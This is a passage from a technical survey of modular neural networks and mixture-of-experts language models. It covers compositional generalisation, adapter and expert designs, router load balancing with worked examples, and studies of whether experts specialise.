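The network with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Networks with learned routing usually did better than the monolithic network, but often only slightly. Their routers left some modules unused and assigned several rules to others, and this became worse as the number of rules grew. Giving the router only the code as input helped somewhat. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well as the modular ones and sometimes better.

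Given enough capacity, the monolithic network could compute everything that the network with assigned modules could, so the difference between them comes from which solution training finds. A designer who can label the rule behind each example should probably use those labels to route examples to modules. If no labels are available, the results give little reason to expect a large gain from modularity.

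These experiments give only indirect evidence about data needs. Every training step used fresh examples, so the experiments did not test how well the networks would learn from a small, fixed dataset. The networks with assigned modules did learn faster, which here means from fewer examples. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each type of network, and their tests outside the training distribution used larger numbers or longer sequences, not new combinations of rules.

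### Training tasks that reveal the modules

Without labels, a network has to discover the modules from examples that mix them. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, worked out when this is possible for hypernetworks, which are networks that produce the weights of another network. A "teacher" holds *M* modules, each a matrix of weights Θᵢ, and creates a task by adding up a few of them in chosen amounts:

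*W* = *z*₁Θ₁ + *z*₂Θ₂ + … + *z*_MΘ_M

A "student" of the same form receives examples of each task but never the amounts *z*ᵢ. Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also solve every other combination of modules, under three main conditions. Each module must appear in at least one training task. The modules must not split into groups that never occur together in a training task. The student must have the same number of modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

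The condition about groups matters even when the training tasks cover every module. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student will probably fail on a task that combines 1 with 6, because nothing in training forces it to put its neurons in the same order for modules 1 to 3 as for modules 4 to 6. The two groups therefore fit together no better than the parts of two separately trained networks. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 removes the problem. Three random tasks for each of these five pairs, 15 in all, are enough to determine every combination of the six modules. In general, the number of tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

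The proof assumes unlimited examples of each task. In experiments with limited examples, hypernetworks did well on combinations of modules left out of training, while two monolithic methods, ANIL and MAML, failed. But when training left out one module entirely, the hypernetworks did worse than both.

A designer rarely knows how many modules the "teacher" has. A somewhat larger student trained better, but it recovered the modules less well once it had more than eight times the teacher's neurons or twice its modules, at least when each task used a module either fully or not at all. Schug and colleagues also found that students did worse on tasks that combined more modules than any training task, and that the amount of data needed seemed to rise steeply with the number of modules. Their proof does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach the modular solution.

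*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends this approach to language models that learn from worked solutions. It distinguishes identification from composition. During identification, training recovers individual skills and the ways of routing information between them. During composition, the model recombines those skills on a new task. The model can reuse an identified skill wherever that skill's prerequisites hold, but a memorised template for a whole solution depends on the context in which the model learned it.

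### When the structure does not match

A modular network with the wrong structure can be worse than having no modules at all. Suppose the price of a house is a size factor multiplied by a location factor, in thousands of euros:

| | Near the centre | Far from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 100 |
| Large | 400 | 200 |

A network that adds the outputs of a size module and a situation module cannot represent this table. It will predict a price of 400 + 100 − 200 = 300 for the large, distant house if it is trained on the other three, but the actual price is 200. More data will not help, because even the best fit to all four prices is wrong by 25 on each. A monolithic network could learn all four prices.

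But three houses are enough if the network applies an exponential function to the sum. The modules can then learn the logarithms of the two factors, and the network predicts the last price as 400 × 100 / 200 = 200. The two designs use the same modules with the same inputs, so whether the network generalises correctly from three examples depends on how it combines the modules' outputs.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compared three networks on functions of this form, χ[ψ₁(*x*₁) + ψ₂(*x*₂)], in which two one-input functions feed a third. One network was fully connected, one had a bottleneck, and one had a separate block for each input. The network with separate blocks generalised to inputs far from the training data. When the target was bell-shaped, its blocks learned the two quadratic functions inside the formula, apart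 from shifts and rescaling that the last part of the network could undo.

Dividing a network into modules helps only on problems that divide in the same way. Salatiello defends modular design with the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no built-in assumption helps a learner on every problem. Good assumptions must therefore suit the problem, and Salatiello infers that engineers should build specialised modules. But a division into modules is itself an assumption, so the theorem doesn't support modules in general.

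As a practical rule, a modular network saves data to the extent that its modules, their inputs and the way they join match the structure of the task. In all these experiments the researchers knew that structure because they had created it. For tasks such as predicting the next word, nobody knows the full list of parts. A designer can be more confident in a division that comes from outside the data, as with the consonants and vowels of Amharic or the separate photographs in a joined image.

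### Combinatorial generalisation from data and scale

Large monolithic networks may not need a designer to build in modules. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of network, on tasks from a teacher much like that of Schug and colleagues. Each network received an input and a description of the task. With more training tasks and larger networks, the networks became able to solve tasks with new combinations of modules.

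Each task used up to three of 16 modules, which gave 696 possible combinations. On tasks left out of training, large enough networks explained between 95% and 100% of the variance in the answers. This held for all six ways of describing the task, including one that used a set of examples instead of an explicit description. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

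Even a larger network may learn a general solution rather than memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a multilayer perceptron can represent the general solution with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising every combination takes exponentially many. The general solution is therefore much simpler for large families of tasks. They did not prove that gradient descent will find it, but in their experiments it often did.

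The successful networks also had something like parts, so a monolithic design does not rule out a modular solution. A linear function of the hidden activity could recover which modules a task used and in what amounts, and this recovery was more accurate in networks that generalised better. The same correlation appeared in four image generators asked to combine several concepts in one picture. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that modules in trained networks can lie along directions that mix many neurons.

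Even at scale, the training data still had to meet certain conditions. The perceptrons also did worse when a module was missing, when groups of modules never occurred together, or when a few modules were rare, though a few very common modules did no harm. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis et al. (2025) separately varied the amount and the diversity of training data for vision models, and found that diversity, rather than quantity alone, drove generalisation to new combinations. The pretrained models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on such combinations but were far from perfect.

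*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) shows how large the effect of variety can be, although it did not compare modular and monolithic designs. A robot learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. It carried out 85.1% of the commands it had not trained on when the vocabulary allowed 180 commands, but only 29% when the vocabulary allowed 48.

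Older results were less encouraging about adding data alone. *-CFQ* (2020) found that new combinations stayed difficult at every training set size, although more data kept helping. But those experiments fixed the model size and the number of training steps, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the model grows with the data. In 2025, Redhardt and colleagues still cited many studies in which larger models continued to do worse on new combinations than on familiar ones.

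The evidence is against the claim that combinatorial generalisation requires a modular architecture, but architecture may still affect how much data a network needs. Redhardt and colleagues accept that it does, because transformers, the networks behind most language models, improved faster with more training tasks than perceptrons did. Even with scale, engineers still have to know the parts of the task, either to design a modular network or to check that the training data for a monolithic one cover enough combinations.

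For a particular task, a designer can compare the two by training a modular and a monolithic network of equal size on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data. The test set should consist of combinations of parts left out of training, but each part should still appear in several training combinations. A random split would mostly test familiar combinations. If the modular network leads only on the small training sets, it is worth building only where data are scarce. If labels for the parts exist, the designer can also train a modular version that uses them for routing. If that version beats the monolithic network but the one with learned routing does not, the division is sound and the problem is in the router. If even the version with labels loses, the division or the way the modules join is probably wrong for the task.

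## Dividing the parameters and connecting the parts

Once a designer knows how to divide a task, they decide which parameters belong to each module and how the modules connect. A module can be anything from a scattered selection of parameters to a whole network. The smallest modules take little storage, but they usually work only with the network they were trained for.

### From masks to whole networks

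| Form of module | What it has to match | What engineers can change without touching the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Every parameter position of one particular network | The choice of active parameters for one task |
| Low-rank adapter | The shape and the values of one weight matrix | The adapter, while the matrix stays frozen |
| Layer | The sizes and meanings of the numbers on either side | The calculation inside, if the outputs keep their meaning |
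| Repeated block | One list size, the same going in and coming out | The number of blocks, usually with further training |
| Expert | The layer's input and output sizes, and the router's expectations | The internal design, with further training |
| Whole network | The format of the input and the answer | Everything inside |

A parameter mask, like the two in the house-price network, takes only one bit per parameter to store, so engineers can keep many masks for one network and apply a different one for each task. Ruder and colleagues cite experiments in which masked networks performed better than chance even though all their weights kept their random starting values, so a mask can hold learned information by itself. A mask does not work with another network, because the same positions hold different weights there.

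A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix *W* without overwriting it. Suppose *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries. The adapter consists of a matrix *A* with 8 rows and 768 columns and a matrix *B* with 768 rows and 8 columns. The layer then computes

(*W* + λ*BA*)*x* = *Wx* + λ*BAx*

where λ is a fixed scale. Training leaves *W* frozen and adjusts only the 12,288 entries of *A* and *B*, about 2% as many. Afterwards engineers can add λ*BA* to *W*, so that the model runs as fast as before, and subtract it again to restore the original. The limitation is that the adapter can alter the layer's output in only eight independent directions.

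Other adapters are small networks inserted between the layers of a frozen model. A bottleneck adapter might compress a vector of 768 numbers to 64, apply a nonlinear function, expand the result back to 768 and add it to the original vector. It only has to match the length of the model's vectors, but engineers can't merge it into the existing weights, so it adds computation every time the model runs. A prefix is a set of learned vectors placed in front of the input. Prefixes need very few parameters but lengthen the input. According to Ruder and colleagues, prompt-tuning methods of this kind also need large models to perform decently.

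Layers differ mainly in which connections they allow. A fully connected layer that turns an image of 100 × 100 pixels into another of the same size has 100 million weights. A convolutional layer can do this with nine, because each output depends only on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels and every patch uses the same weights. Engineers can swap one type for the other wherever the sizes agree, but they have to train the new layer to produce numbers that the next layer can use. Sun and Guyon cite a finding that two very different image networks, Inception and ResNet, learn features that are almost linear transformations of each other. A single matrix might therefore convert one network's features into the other's, even though the individual features don't match.

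A block is a group of layers that designers repeat. A ResNet block computes *x* + *f*(*x*), where a skip connection carries *x* past the layers that compute *f*. If a new block's *f* returns zero, the network's outputs stay the same, so engineers can insert the block and continue training. Repetition also makes automated design manageable. The benchmark NAS-Bench-101 limits the search to blocks with at most seven nodes and nine connections, and fixes how the blocks stack. Looped models reuse the parameters too, by running one block several times.

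Experts are sub-networks that sit side by side in one layer. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) point out in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that experts in principle only need to have the same input size and the same output size, so one could be deeper than another. In their experiments, all experts had the same design. Whole networks give engineers the most freedom when the output has a fixed meaning outside the system, as with the text reader that returns a string.

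### Fixed arrangements

In static composition, every input goes through the same arrangement of modules. The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which each module's output is the next one's input. The modules in a chain need not correspond to sub-tasks. In most deep networks, they extract simple features first and more abstract ones later.

An ensemble is also static, with its modules side by side. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, works much like an ensemble of overlapping networks. A tree has a shared trunk and a separate branch, or head, for each task, like a frozen pretrained model with several new last layers. Chains, ensembles and trees are special cases of the directed acyclic graph. More irregular graphs typically come from automated searches.

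Complete networks can also work together while doing different jobs. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones, which provides feedback for training the first. Some systems that learn tasks in sequence add a network that generates examples of earlier tasks, so that the main network keeps training on them. Because these networks exchange outputs such as images, an engineer can redesign one without changing the other's architecture, although each still depends on the other during training.

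### Letting the input or the task choose

In conditional composition, the input or the task determines which modules run. An early-exit network skips its remaining layers once its prediction is confident enough. The neural module networks in the letter-and-digit experiments assemble a layout for each question. In the Guaraní parser, the modules that run depend on the task.

Salatiello and Ruder and colleagues describe such systems in nearly the same way, with modules *m*ⱼ, a routing function *r* and an aggregation function. The routing function gives every module a weight αⱼ, and the aggregation function combines the outputs of the modules that run. Most systems add them up:

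*y* = Σ αⱼ *m*ⱼ(*x*), with (α₁, …, α_M) = *r*(*x*, *t*)

Here *t* identifies the task, if that information is available. An ensemble of five networks is the special case in which every weight is always 1/5.

Aggregation can also use attention, a learned mechanism that sets the weights by comparing each module's output with the input, so every module has to run first. Averaging the modules' parameters and running the result once takes less computation, but it matches averaging their outputs only for linear modules. Suppose one module returns max(0, *x*) and another max(0, −*x*). For *x* = 2, their outputs are 2 and 0, which average to 1. Their parameters are 1 and −1, which average to 0, so the averaged module returns 0.

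### One mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

Conditional composition is now used mainly in language models. In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's list of numbers separately. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) defines a mixture-of-experts layer as one that replaces this network with *n* parallel networks, called experts, and a router that picks *k* of them for each token.

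Take a layer with four experts that uses two per token. The router multiplies the token's list by a small matrix with one row per expert, and gets four scores, here 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
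| *e* to the power of the score | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Probability | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Weight after keeping the top two | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The layer keeps the two largest probabilities and renormalises them, which means dividing each by their sum, 0.88. Only experts 1 and 2 then process the token. If expert 1 returns (4, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 10), the layer's output is

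0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 10) = (2.92, 2.70)

The model does not run experts 3 and 4 on this token, so the token's task loss does not change their parameters. The router learns through the weights. If a larger weight for expert 1 would have lowered the loss, gradient descent raises expert 1's score relative to expert 2's.

In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) successfully trained models that send each token to only one expert. Shazeer and colleagues had expected a router to need at least two experts per token so that it could learn by comparing them. The Switch models multiply the chosen expert's output by its original probability, 0.64 in the example. If they renormalised that probability over the one chosen expert, it would always be 1, and the router would get no gradient from the task loss.

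Choosing the top *k* makes the output jump when two experts swap places in the ranking. Shazeer and colleagues call these discontinuities "theoretically scary" but saw no trouble from them in practice. Training did diverge, however, when Fedus and colleagues used 16-bit numbers throughout. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the router fixed this, and the model still processed 1,390 examples a second, compared with 1,160 when everything used 32 bits.

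### Module collapse and load balancing

Routers tend to favour a few experts, a problem called module collapse. An expert that happens to be slightly better early on gets more tokens, learns faster and so attracts still more tokens, while the others stay untrained. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of routing and found that collapse (47%) and load imbalance (39%) were characteristic problems of routing inside networks.

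The usual remedy adds a term to the loss. For *n* experts and a batch of tokens, Fedus and colleagues use

*L*_balance = α · *n* · Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert *i*, and α, here a constant, is 0.01. With four experts and one choice per token, perfectly even use gives 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1 before multiplying by α. If every token goes to expert 1 with an average probability of 0.7, the result is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8.

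The shares *f*ᵢ come from counting, so they have no useful gradient. The gradient flows through *P*ᵢ instead, with a slope of α*nf*ᵢ, so it pushes down hardest on the probabilities of the busiest experts. But a score near 1 does not guarantee even use. If the router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.28 and each of the other three 0.24 for every token, all tokens go to expert 1, yet the score is only 1.12. So engineers should also monitor the shares directly.

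Shazeer and colleagues had used two balancing losses. The first evened out the total weight of each expert, but an expert that receives 10 tokens at a weight of 0.9 has the same total as one that receives 90 tokens at 0.1. The second loss therefore evened out the number of tokens each expert received.

Uneven token counts matter because experts usually run on different processors, and the others must wait for the busiest one. Fedus and colleagues gave each expert a fixed capacity equal to the number of tokens divided by the number of experts, times a safety factor. With 800 tokens, four experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert can take 250 tokens. If 300 tokens choose the same expert, 50 of them bypass the layer through the skip connection. In the Switch experiments, fewer than 1% of tokens typically did so.

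Even when tokens are spread evenly across experts, each expert processes only a fraction of the batch. If 1,024 tokens each use 8 of 256 experts, each expert gets 32 tokens, which is too few to use the hardware efficiently. Shazeer and colleagues solved this by pooling tokens from all devices before sending them to the experts.

A balancing loss also pulls the router away from whatever routing is best for the task. Many recent models avoid it by giving every expert a bias that counts only in the selection. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) updates the biases after each training step with

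ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + 0.02 · sign(1/*n* − *f*ᵢ)

so an underused expert gains 0.02 and an overused one loses 0.02. Suppose that in the four-expert example, expert 2 has been overused for four steps and expert 3 underused, while the other biases are zero. If the layer ranks experts by probability plus bias, expert 2 now has 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16 and expert 3 has 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17, so expert 3 takes the second place. The output weights still come from the original probabilities. They are 0.88 for expert 1 and 0.12 for expert 3. *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) balances 128 experts per layer in much the same way, with smaller steps of 0.001 and no balancing loss.

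Another solution reverses the choice, so that each expert picks a fixed number of tokens. This guarantees an even load, but a token that no expert picks gets no processing in that layer.

### Hard and soft routing

Hard routing switches each module fully on or off. If the router picked only one expert using the scores above, expert 1 would have a weight of 1 and the others 0. Small changes to the router's parameters almost never change this choice, so the slope of the loss with respect to those parameters is almost always zero and ordinary gradient descent can't train the router. Designers instead use reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or a smooth, randomised approximation of the on–off decision.

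Soft routing runs all four experts with weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Gradient descent works without any special methods, but every input runs the whole layer and every update changes every module. Top-*k* routing is a compromise that selects a few experts, which saves computation, and gives them soft weights, which lets the router learn. Mai and colleagues, who count any discrete selection as hard, found hard selection in 70% of studies of routing inside networks. It was even more common in studies of systems that choose between whole models (83%) or assign work to software agents (91%), probably because running every candidate in those systems takes so much computation.

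Those larger systems have the same general form and some of the same failures. For example, routing has collapsed when the router sends nearly every question to the largest available model, and the operator then pays for routing that no longer saves money.

### Routing by token and by task

Most language models route each token separately in each mixture-of-experts layer. This needs no labels and gives the router many decisions to learn from. But if load balancing keeps the load even across experts, a long list of dates can't all go to the expert best suited to dates, so other experts must learn to process dates too. Ruder and colleagues warn that modules may relearn similar concepts for this reason, and cite evidence that token routing can hurt performance on text unlike the training data.

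Task-level routing sends every input from a task to the same modules. A designer who knows which modules each task needs can list them in a table of zeros and ones, with a row per task and a column per module. To run a task, the operator then has to load only the modules marked 1 in its row, which token-level routing seldom allows. Task labels also make the router less prone to collapse. But someone has to supply the task's identity or train a classifier to guess it, and a fixed table can't respond to a text that changes subject halfway through. Sentence-level routing falls between token-level and task-level routing. It averages the vectors of a sentence's tokens and makes one routing decision from the result.

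In Mittal and colleagues' experiments with artificial rules, assigned modules did better than learned routing. Ruder and colleagues cite one contrary case, in which researchers built the tasks from known skills but learned routing sometimes did better than an expert's assignment. An assignment that looks right to people may still be a poor way to share parameters.

The form of the modules can be chosen separately from the routing. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), for instance, uses LoRA adapters as the experts. Training freezes the pretrained weights and updates only the adapters and the routing parameters, with a balancing loss to prevent collapse.

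### From vowels to trillions of parameters

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed a system of separate networks that each learn to handle a subset of the training cases. When the task was to tell vowels apart, training divided it into sub-tasks that very simple networks could solve. The mixture made up the whole model, and its purpose was to divide the work sensibly among the networks.

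Eigen and colleagues suggested in 2013 that a deep network could contain several mixtures, each with its own router. Shazeer and colleagues used many experts and selected them sparsely. They placed a mixture between two recurrent layers of a language model. Four experts were active for each word, which kept the computation at about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. With four experts in total, the model did about as well as ordinary networks that used equal computation. With 4,096 experts, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower. Their largest models had up to 137 billion parameters.

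In 2020, GShard applied mixtures of experts to transformers in a model with more than 600 billion parameters. The largest Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion. The Switch experiments show how much training time the extra parameters saved. All models in the table were trained on the same 32 processor cores, and the two mixture-of-experts models had 128 experts in every other feed-forward layer and a capacity factor of 1.

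| Model | Examples per second | Hours to reach the target quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, base size | 1,600 | Did not reach it |
| Ordinary transformer, large | 470 | 131.1 |
| Mixture, two experts per token | 860 | 80.1 |
| Mixture, one expert per token | 1,000 | 62.8 |

The advantage of using one expert per token depends on the capacity factor. With a capacity factor of 2, the model with two experts per token reached the target in 68.7 hours, while the model with one took 72.8 hours.

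Later designers returned to several experts per token but made each one smaller. A layer that uses 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and using 8 of 64 keeps the computation the same but allows about 4.4 billion combinations. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such fine-grained experts as part of the most common design in 2026, often together with a shared expert that processes every token. The family of open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) follows this pattern but keeps ordinary feed-forward networks in the first three layers.

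Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 shows how far the approach has gone. Its 2026 model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, meaning they take part in processing any one token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the model's expert counts. Its successor, described on Moonshot AI's page *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, also has 2.8 trillion parameters. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from a South Korean government project, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), from India, describe smaller models.

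| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 |
| Indic-first model | 31.7 billion | 3.3 billion | 10.4% | 6 of 128 |

The active share is larger than the share of experts because some parameters work on every token. In the Indic-first model, a routed expert has 9,977,856 parameters and the shared expert has twice as many. Across 23 layers, this gives

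total: (128 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) × 23 ≈ 29.8 billion

active: (6 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) × 23 ≈ 1.8 billion

The remaining 1.5 billion active parameters belong mostly to attention and other parts that always run. Some counting conventions include the table that turns input tokens into lists of numbers, which would raise the active count from 3.3 to 3.75 billion.

### Why cheap computation needs so little modularity

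These designs are usually meant to reduce computation. A.X K2's developers, for example, added capacity by raising the number of routed experts from 192 to 256, while keeping the active parameters at 33 billion. The designs do not save memory in the same way. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, mixtures also overfit more when training repeats the same data. Fedus and colleagues reduced the memory needed by training a small ordinary network to imitate a large mixture. This shrank the model by up to 99% but kept only about 30% of the mixture's gain in quality.

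A layer saves computation by leaving most experts idle for each token. This does not require the experts to be autonomous or replaceable, and joint training does not encourage either property. The router, the attention layers and the experts all adjust to one another. Because the layer adds the outputs of several experts together, one expert can compensate for another's errors, as the members of a jointly trained ensemble do. An expert from a separately trained model would therefore have the same interface problem as the engineers' size modules, and the router's scores would still be fitted to the previous expert.

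## Making the modules specialise

Dividing a layer into experts fixes which parameters belong together, but not what each expert learns. Two experts may learn the same job, or one job may be spread over all of them. A designer who wants specialised modules therefore needs to know when experts specialise on their own, and what to change when they don't.

### Two sub-networks that need to share one bit

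In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a small test case with an obvious ideal division of labour. Two sub-networks of 100 neurons each receive a different handwritten digit. The system must return one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each sub-network can recognise its own digit and pass on only a single bit saying whether it is odd or even.

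Every neuron connects to all the neurons in its own sub-network. Between the sub-networks, Béna and Goodman allowed a fraction *p* of the 10,000 possible links in each direction, from a single link up to all of them. They measured the separation with *Q*, a common statistic in network science. It takes the share of links that lie inside modules and subtracts the share expected if the links ran at random. Here the two shares are 1/(1 + *p*) and 1/2, so

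*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2

*Q* is 0 when every link is present and approaches 0.5 as the links between the sub-networks disappear.

Specialisation is harder to measure than links, and the researchers used three measures. For the first, they passed each sub-network's output through a bottleneck of five neurons and trained a new output layer on those to see which digit it could read. They needed the bottleneck because so much of the image survives in 100 neurons that a new output layer can read the digit even when the recurrent weights are random. For the second, they searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many lay in each sub-network. For the third, they compared a sub-network's activity across inputs that had one digit in common.

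On the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when *Q* passed 0.49, which corresponds to fewer than 100 of the 10,000 links. The second measure rose earlier, but only slightly until *Q* reached about 0.4, or 1,100 links. At a *Q* of 0.35, which Béna and Goodman consider high, a network could have almost no specialisation.

In the later journal version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) cut the modules to 25 neurons and replaced the search over weights with an ablation test. They scored each module's specialisation as its accuracy on one digit minus its accuracy on the other, after rescaling both so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1. If a module's activity reveals its own digit 91% of the time and the other 28% of the time, the rescaled accuracies are 0.9 and 0.2, and its specialisation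 is 0.7.

Specialisation was again weak even in networks with a *Q* above 0.4. It also depended on the data. When the same digit often appeared on both sides, the modules did not specialise, because knowing one digit helped to guess the other. They specialised more when their inputs came from two separate sets of letters.

When both modules saw both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules specialised when one module became too small to recognise both digits. A shared output layer also led to more specialisation than separate outputs. When each module had its own output and the more confident one answered, a single module often made all the decisions and so had to know both digits.

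Specialisation changed even within a single run. In densely linked networks it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, and with noisy images it kept falling afterwards. Measuring only at the end could therefore miss a division of labour that existed earlier.

These networks are tiny, and the measures cover only the two modules the researchers defined. Specialised groups of neurons could cross the boundary between them, as they did in Saha and colleagues' networks. Still, the result is a warning for larger designs. The loss doesn't reward a module for not using information it can get, and such information is easy to get in a mixture-of-experts model, because every expert adds its output to a list of numbers that all later layers can use.

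### Do experts in language models specialise?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested the common belief that a mixture of experts sends mathematics to some experts and law to others. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, an academic knowledge test, into nine domains and ran the questions through three open models. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per layer, DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses 6 of 64 plus two shared experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128.

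For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities and listed as many of the top experts as the model uses per token. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78, while two random lists of eight out of 64 score about 0.07. The average similarity was about 0.87 in all three models, and the lowest value was 0.53, in Qwen3.

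Wang and colleagues call the experts that consistently rank high in nearly every domain a "standing committee". These committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight. The researchers suggest that load balancing may hold models back by working against this natural concentration.

The high overlap may partly reflect the format of the test. By default, the researchers read the router's probabilities at the last token of each question. All MMLU questions are multiple-choice, so a law question and a chemistry question may end in much the same way. To check this, they repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups, and again found small committees, but with mostly different members. In the 14 layers they list, the web-text and MMLU committees are identical in one layer and share no members in six. So a committee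 can evidently be stable across school subjects but still change with the kind of text.

The researchers also switched off committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this cut the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and raised the share of questions without an answer from 3% to between 36% and 38%. On the questions it did answer, the model did worse than random guessing among four options. The removal seems to have broken something basic, such as the ability to follow the answer format. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with switching off random experts or equally active ones, so the damage may not be specific to committees.

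Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion, partly from the same models. They looked for the passages where each expert contributed most, measured as the size of its output times its routing weight. A language model read 20 of these passages, along with the words that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. A second language model then had to use this description to distinguish new passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts in the layer were active.

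Most of the several hundred descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines missed passages and false alarms, with 1 as the best score. Many described narrow operations:

| Model and layer | What the expert does |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Continues chemical and biological word endings, such as "-amine" |
| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15 | Continues phrases after "and" or "or" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Promotes words typical of patents and legal documents |
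| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas |
| Qwen3, layer 44 | Completes the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

To test the descriptions on new text, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences that should activate a particular expert. In "the elephant in the room", one expert should respond to the second "the" and promote "room". For 30 random OLMoE experts, the expected expert was usually among the layer's eight largest contributors to the target word. When the sentence was written for a different expert, the router did not select the expert being tested in 80% of cases.

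They also sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promoted differed from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with fine clusters than with broad ones. Some increase is expected, since merging clusters can hide differences between experts but not create them. But the size of the increase suggests that experts in late layers differ mainly within broad topics.

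### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of specialisation. Wang and colleagues consider an expert specialised if it serves some subjects and not others, whereas Herbst and colleagues consider it specialised if it performs one narrow operation in any subject that requires it. An expert that closes brackets in formulas is specialised by the second definition, even though it would serve physics, chemistry and economics.

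The studies also use different units of analysis. Wang and colleagues compare the few busiest experts after averaging over a whole domain, while Herbst and colleagues look at single experts at the moments when they contribute most. Suppose a layer has four experts with these shares of the work:

| | Common words | Punctuation | Legal terms | Biological terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law texts | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0% |
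| Biology texts | 45% | 35% | 0% | 20% |

The same two experts rank highest in both domains, so the Jaccard similarity is 1, even though each of the four experts specialises in something different. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' examples, in which committee members handled question words and words such as "the" and "in", while chemical symbols and financial jargon went to many other experts.

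The two results are therefore largely compatible, but neither shows that removing an expert damages only its own part of the work. Wang and colleagues removed experts but report only the overall effect on MMLU. Herbst and colleagues tested specific jobs without removing any experts, and a description based on peak contributions may miss much of an expert's ordinary work. The models Wang and colleagues tested and those whose experts Herbst and colleagues described have at most 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

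For a designer, the practical problem remains that an operator can't load only the part of the model that knows medicine.

### One pool of experts for each document

*EMO* addresses this problem by changing the training. Its developers start from the observation that the tokens of one document usually belong to the same domain. For each document, the router averages its probabilities *p*ₜ over all *T* tokens and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages:

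pool = top *d* experts by (1/*T*) Σ *p*ₜ

Every token in the document must then choose its experts from this pool. Take a document of three tokens in a layer with four experts, where the pool holds two experts and each token uses one:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
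| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

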